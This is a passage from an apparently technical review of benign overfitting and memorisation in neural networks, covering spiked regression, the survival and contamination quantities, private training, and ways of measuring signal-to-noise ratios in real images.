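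Xu and Chen raised Γ to 1,400 by increasing the variance in a single direction, which puts about three quarters of the squared noise length in that direction. The noise patch is then close to a class feature with a random sign and size. The theorem requires the variance to be spread over many directions and the network to be much wider than 100 neurons, so the simulation demonstrates the mechanism in a setting the proof does not cover.

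On real images, Xu and Chen score each training image by how much the squared size of its class's covariance matrix falls when that image is left out. Computing the score doesn't require a trained network. The high-scoring images were scrawled digits in MNIST and hard-to-recognise objects in CIFAR-10. Removing them lowered test accuracy much more than removing the same share of low-scoring images, both for LeNet on MNIST and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This agrees with the theorem, but also with any theory in which unusual images add information.

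Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide a sharper test in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*. Private training limits how much any one example can affect the network, so it should mainly reduce accuracy on inputs that depend on memorisation. On synthetic data with a weak signal and a strong noise correlation, ordinarily trained networks learned signal and noise to a similar extent, while networks trained privately with ε = 8 learned much less noise. They then ranked MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by the covariance score. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate across the ranking, but private networks were much less accurate on the most atypical images.

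Memorisation may also help in ways this theorem does not describe. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine rare features it has memorised separately.

### Alignment in spiked regression

Class-specific covariance adds a second ratio. Direction can also matter. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2025) shows that two problems with the same signal and noise strengths can have different outcomes, depending on the direction of the target vector β relative to the spike. Each input in the paper's model is the sum of a spike and noise. The spike is a random multiple of a fixed unit vector u and has variance γ, while the noise has variance 1 in every direction. The ratio of input dimension to training examples is c = d/n. The target is the inner product of the input with β, plus label noise, and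 the model is the shortest weight vector that fits every training target.

If β has length 1 and there is no label noise, their formula for the excess error simplifies. When β is perpendicular to u, the error is 1 − 1/c. When β lies along u, it is

(1 − 1/c) · c²(1 + γ)/(c + γ)².

The table shows the case c = 100. Its last column gives the error of the aligned target divided by that target's own variance, 1 + γ.

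| Spike variance γ | Error, β perpendicular to u | Error, β along u | Share of variance missed, β along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.9 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 25 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 8.2 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.0001% |

With an aligned target, strengthening the spike first raises the error and then lowers it. If γ increases with c, but more slowly than c², the error grows without bound as c rises, which Li and Sonthalia call catastrophic overfitting. Alignment lowers the error only when γ exceeds c(c − 2), which is 9,800 when c = 100.

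Much of this surprise comes from the scale of the target. A stronger spike makes an aligned target vary more, so the error can be larger. The share of the variance that the model misses falls steadily as γ grows. A classifier's error does not depend on the scale of the target, so the catastrophic case has no direct counterpart in classification. The direction of the target still matters after accounting for scale, however. At γ = 100, the model misses 25% of the variance if the target lies along the spike and 99% if it is perpendicular, although the inputs are identical.

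Li and Sonthalia also let the target depend on the spike and the noise with different weights. A linear model then cannot recover the target exactly, and benign overfitting never occurs if training and test data follow the same rule. When the spike and the noise have equal total variance, alignment helps only if the ratio of the spike weight to the noise weight lies between 1/c and 2 − 1/c. In three-layer ReLU networks, alignment raised the error for spike weights of 0.1 and 10 and lowered it for a weight of 1. These are absolute errors too, so the larger variance of the target may explain part of the increase at 10.

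### When more information makes interpolation worse

The best classifier for two joined blocks of input is at least as accurate as the best classifier for either block, because it can ignore the other block. An interpolating classifier cannot ignore a block in this way, and Liu and Xia's analysis shows why joining two blocks that each give benign overfitting can make the overfitting harmful.

They separate the one direction that predicts the label, with variance λ, from the nuisance directions. Let k be the number of unusually strong nuisance directions, S the total variance of the others and R their effective dimension. Up to constants, two quantities then describe the fitted classifier:

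survival = nλ/(nλ + S), contamination = k/n + n/R.

Survival is the share of the predictive signal that remains after fitting, and contamination measures the random variation that the nuisance directions add. Liu and Xia prove that overfitting is benign if Δ = contamination/survival² tends to zero. When k is below a fixed small fraction of n, overfitting is benign only if Δ tends to zero.

In their example, the first block has n⁴ very weak nuisance directions, which add almost no contamination but together absorb most of the signal. The second has √n strong nuisance directions, which add contamination but leave the signal intact. The approximate values for n = 100 are as follows.

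| Input | Survival | Contamination | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Second block | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

Two blocks that each give benign overfitting alone can fail to do so when joined, because the joined input has the low survival of one block and the high contamination of the other. Two blocks that are not benign alone can also give benign overfitting together. Liu and Xia construct inputs for which joining the blocks makes classification benign while regression stays non-benign, even though both tasks use the same hidden score. No ratio computed from only the inputs and that score can therefore predict correctly for each task whether overfitting is benign.

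### What a one-ratio model can explain

The usual defence of a one-parameter model is that it isolates a mechanism. If the noise is the same for every class and equally strong in all directions, any difference between two trained networks must come from the signal, the sample size or the training method. Researchers can then show, for instance, that the activation max(0, z)^q favours longer patches, an effect that would be mixed with many others in a realistic data set.

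Becker and colleagues offer a test of how far the isolated mechanism extends. In the two-patch model, suppressing memorisation either helps or makes no difference. That prediction holds for full ImageNet and data with flipped labels, but fails for CIFAR-100 and rare classes.

The theory's description of training still seems to apply to the failures. If only n_s examples share a feature, the signal coefficient for that feature receives n_s contributions per step instead of n. With n_s = 1, its update rule is the same as the rule for noise, so a network learns a feature it has seen only once through the same process that the theory calls noise memorisation. The theory goes wrong on new inputs because it assumes that nothing stored from a single example will appear again.

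Models with one signal vector per class also omit the case where a class has several features and the easiest one is misleading. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues argue that memorisation is especially harmful here. A network can fit most examples through a spurious feature, such as a background that usually accompanies the object, and memorise the exceptions. As in Allen-Zhu and Li's model, nothing then pushes it to learn the other feature, which here is the reliable one, and a stronger spurious signal makes the problem worse.

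The results of Liu and Xia support the defence in a different way, since a single number, Δ, decides the outcome for a whole family of covariances. For equal noise in every direction, k = 0, S = σ_p²d and R = d. If we set λ = ‖μ‖², as in the mixture model, then

Δ = (1 + 1/(n·SNR²))² · n/d.

When n·SNR² is small, this is about 1/(n·d·SNR⁴), the inverse of the quantity that governs linear classifiers and ReLU networks. When n·SNR² is large, it is about n/d, which matches the ceiling for linear classifiers with flipped labels. One number can therefore be enough, but for general noise that number depends on all the variances and on which direction predicts the label.

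### Finding signal and noise in real images

To compute SNR for a set of photographs, we would have to decide which part of each image is signal. The simplest choice is to treat half the difference between two class averages as μ and all variation within a class as noise. But that variation includes pose, lighting and subtype as well as camera grain, so the features that distinguish a rare breed of dog would count as noise, even though Feldman and Zhang found subtype useful.

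Most experiments instead manipulate the ratio by adding noise to real images, as Huang and colleagues and Han and colleagues did. This noise is independent from one image to the next, as the theory requires, and the experimenter knows its strength, but the image's own variation is not counted.

Zhang and colleagues describe the signal strength and noise correlation of real data as "inherent and immutable" and use the covariance score as a substitute. That score identifies atypical images but does not separate useful from useless variation. Influence does, because it measures whether a memorised image changes predictions on other images. Influence can be estimated without knowing μ or σ_p, as can Nikolaou's disagreement rate, but estimating influence requires training thousands of networks.

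Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features fixed and retrained only the last layer on random subsets, which was 720 times faster than retraining the full network. Only 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 with full retraining. The fixed features already contained the memorised information, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer changed almost nothing.

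The same problem affects any measurement of SNR in a network's hidden layers, where distances between images reflect their content better than pixel distances do. Becker and colleagues could predict almost none of the random labels from the first layer of their ImageNet network, but a large share from the last layers. A ratio computed in those last layers from the training images would treat memorised detail as part of the data. A reliable estimate has to use images that the network did not see in training, such as the 30% left out of each of Feldman and Zhang's subsets.
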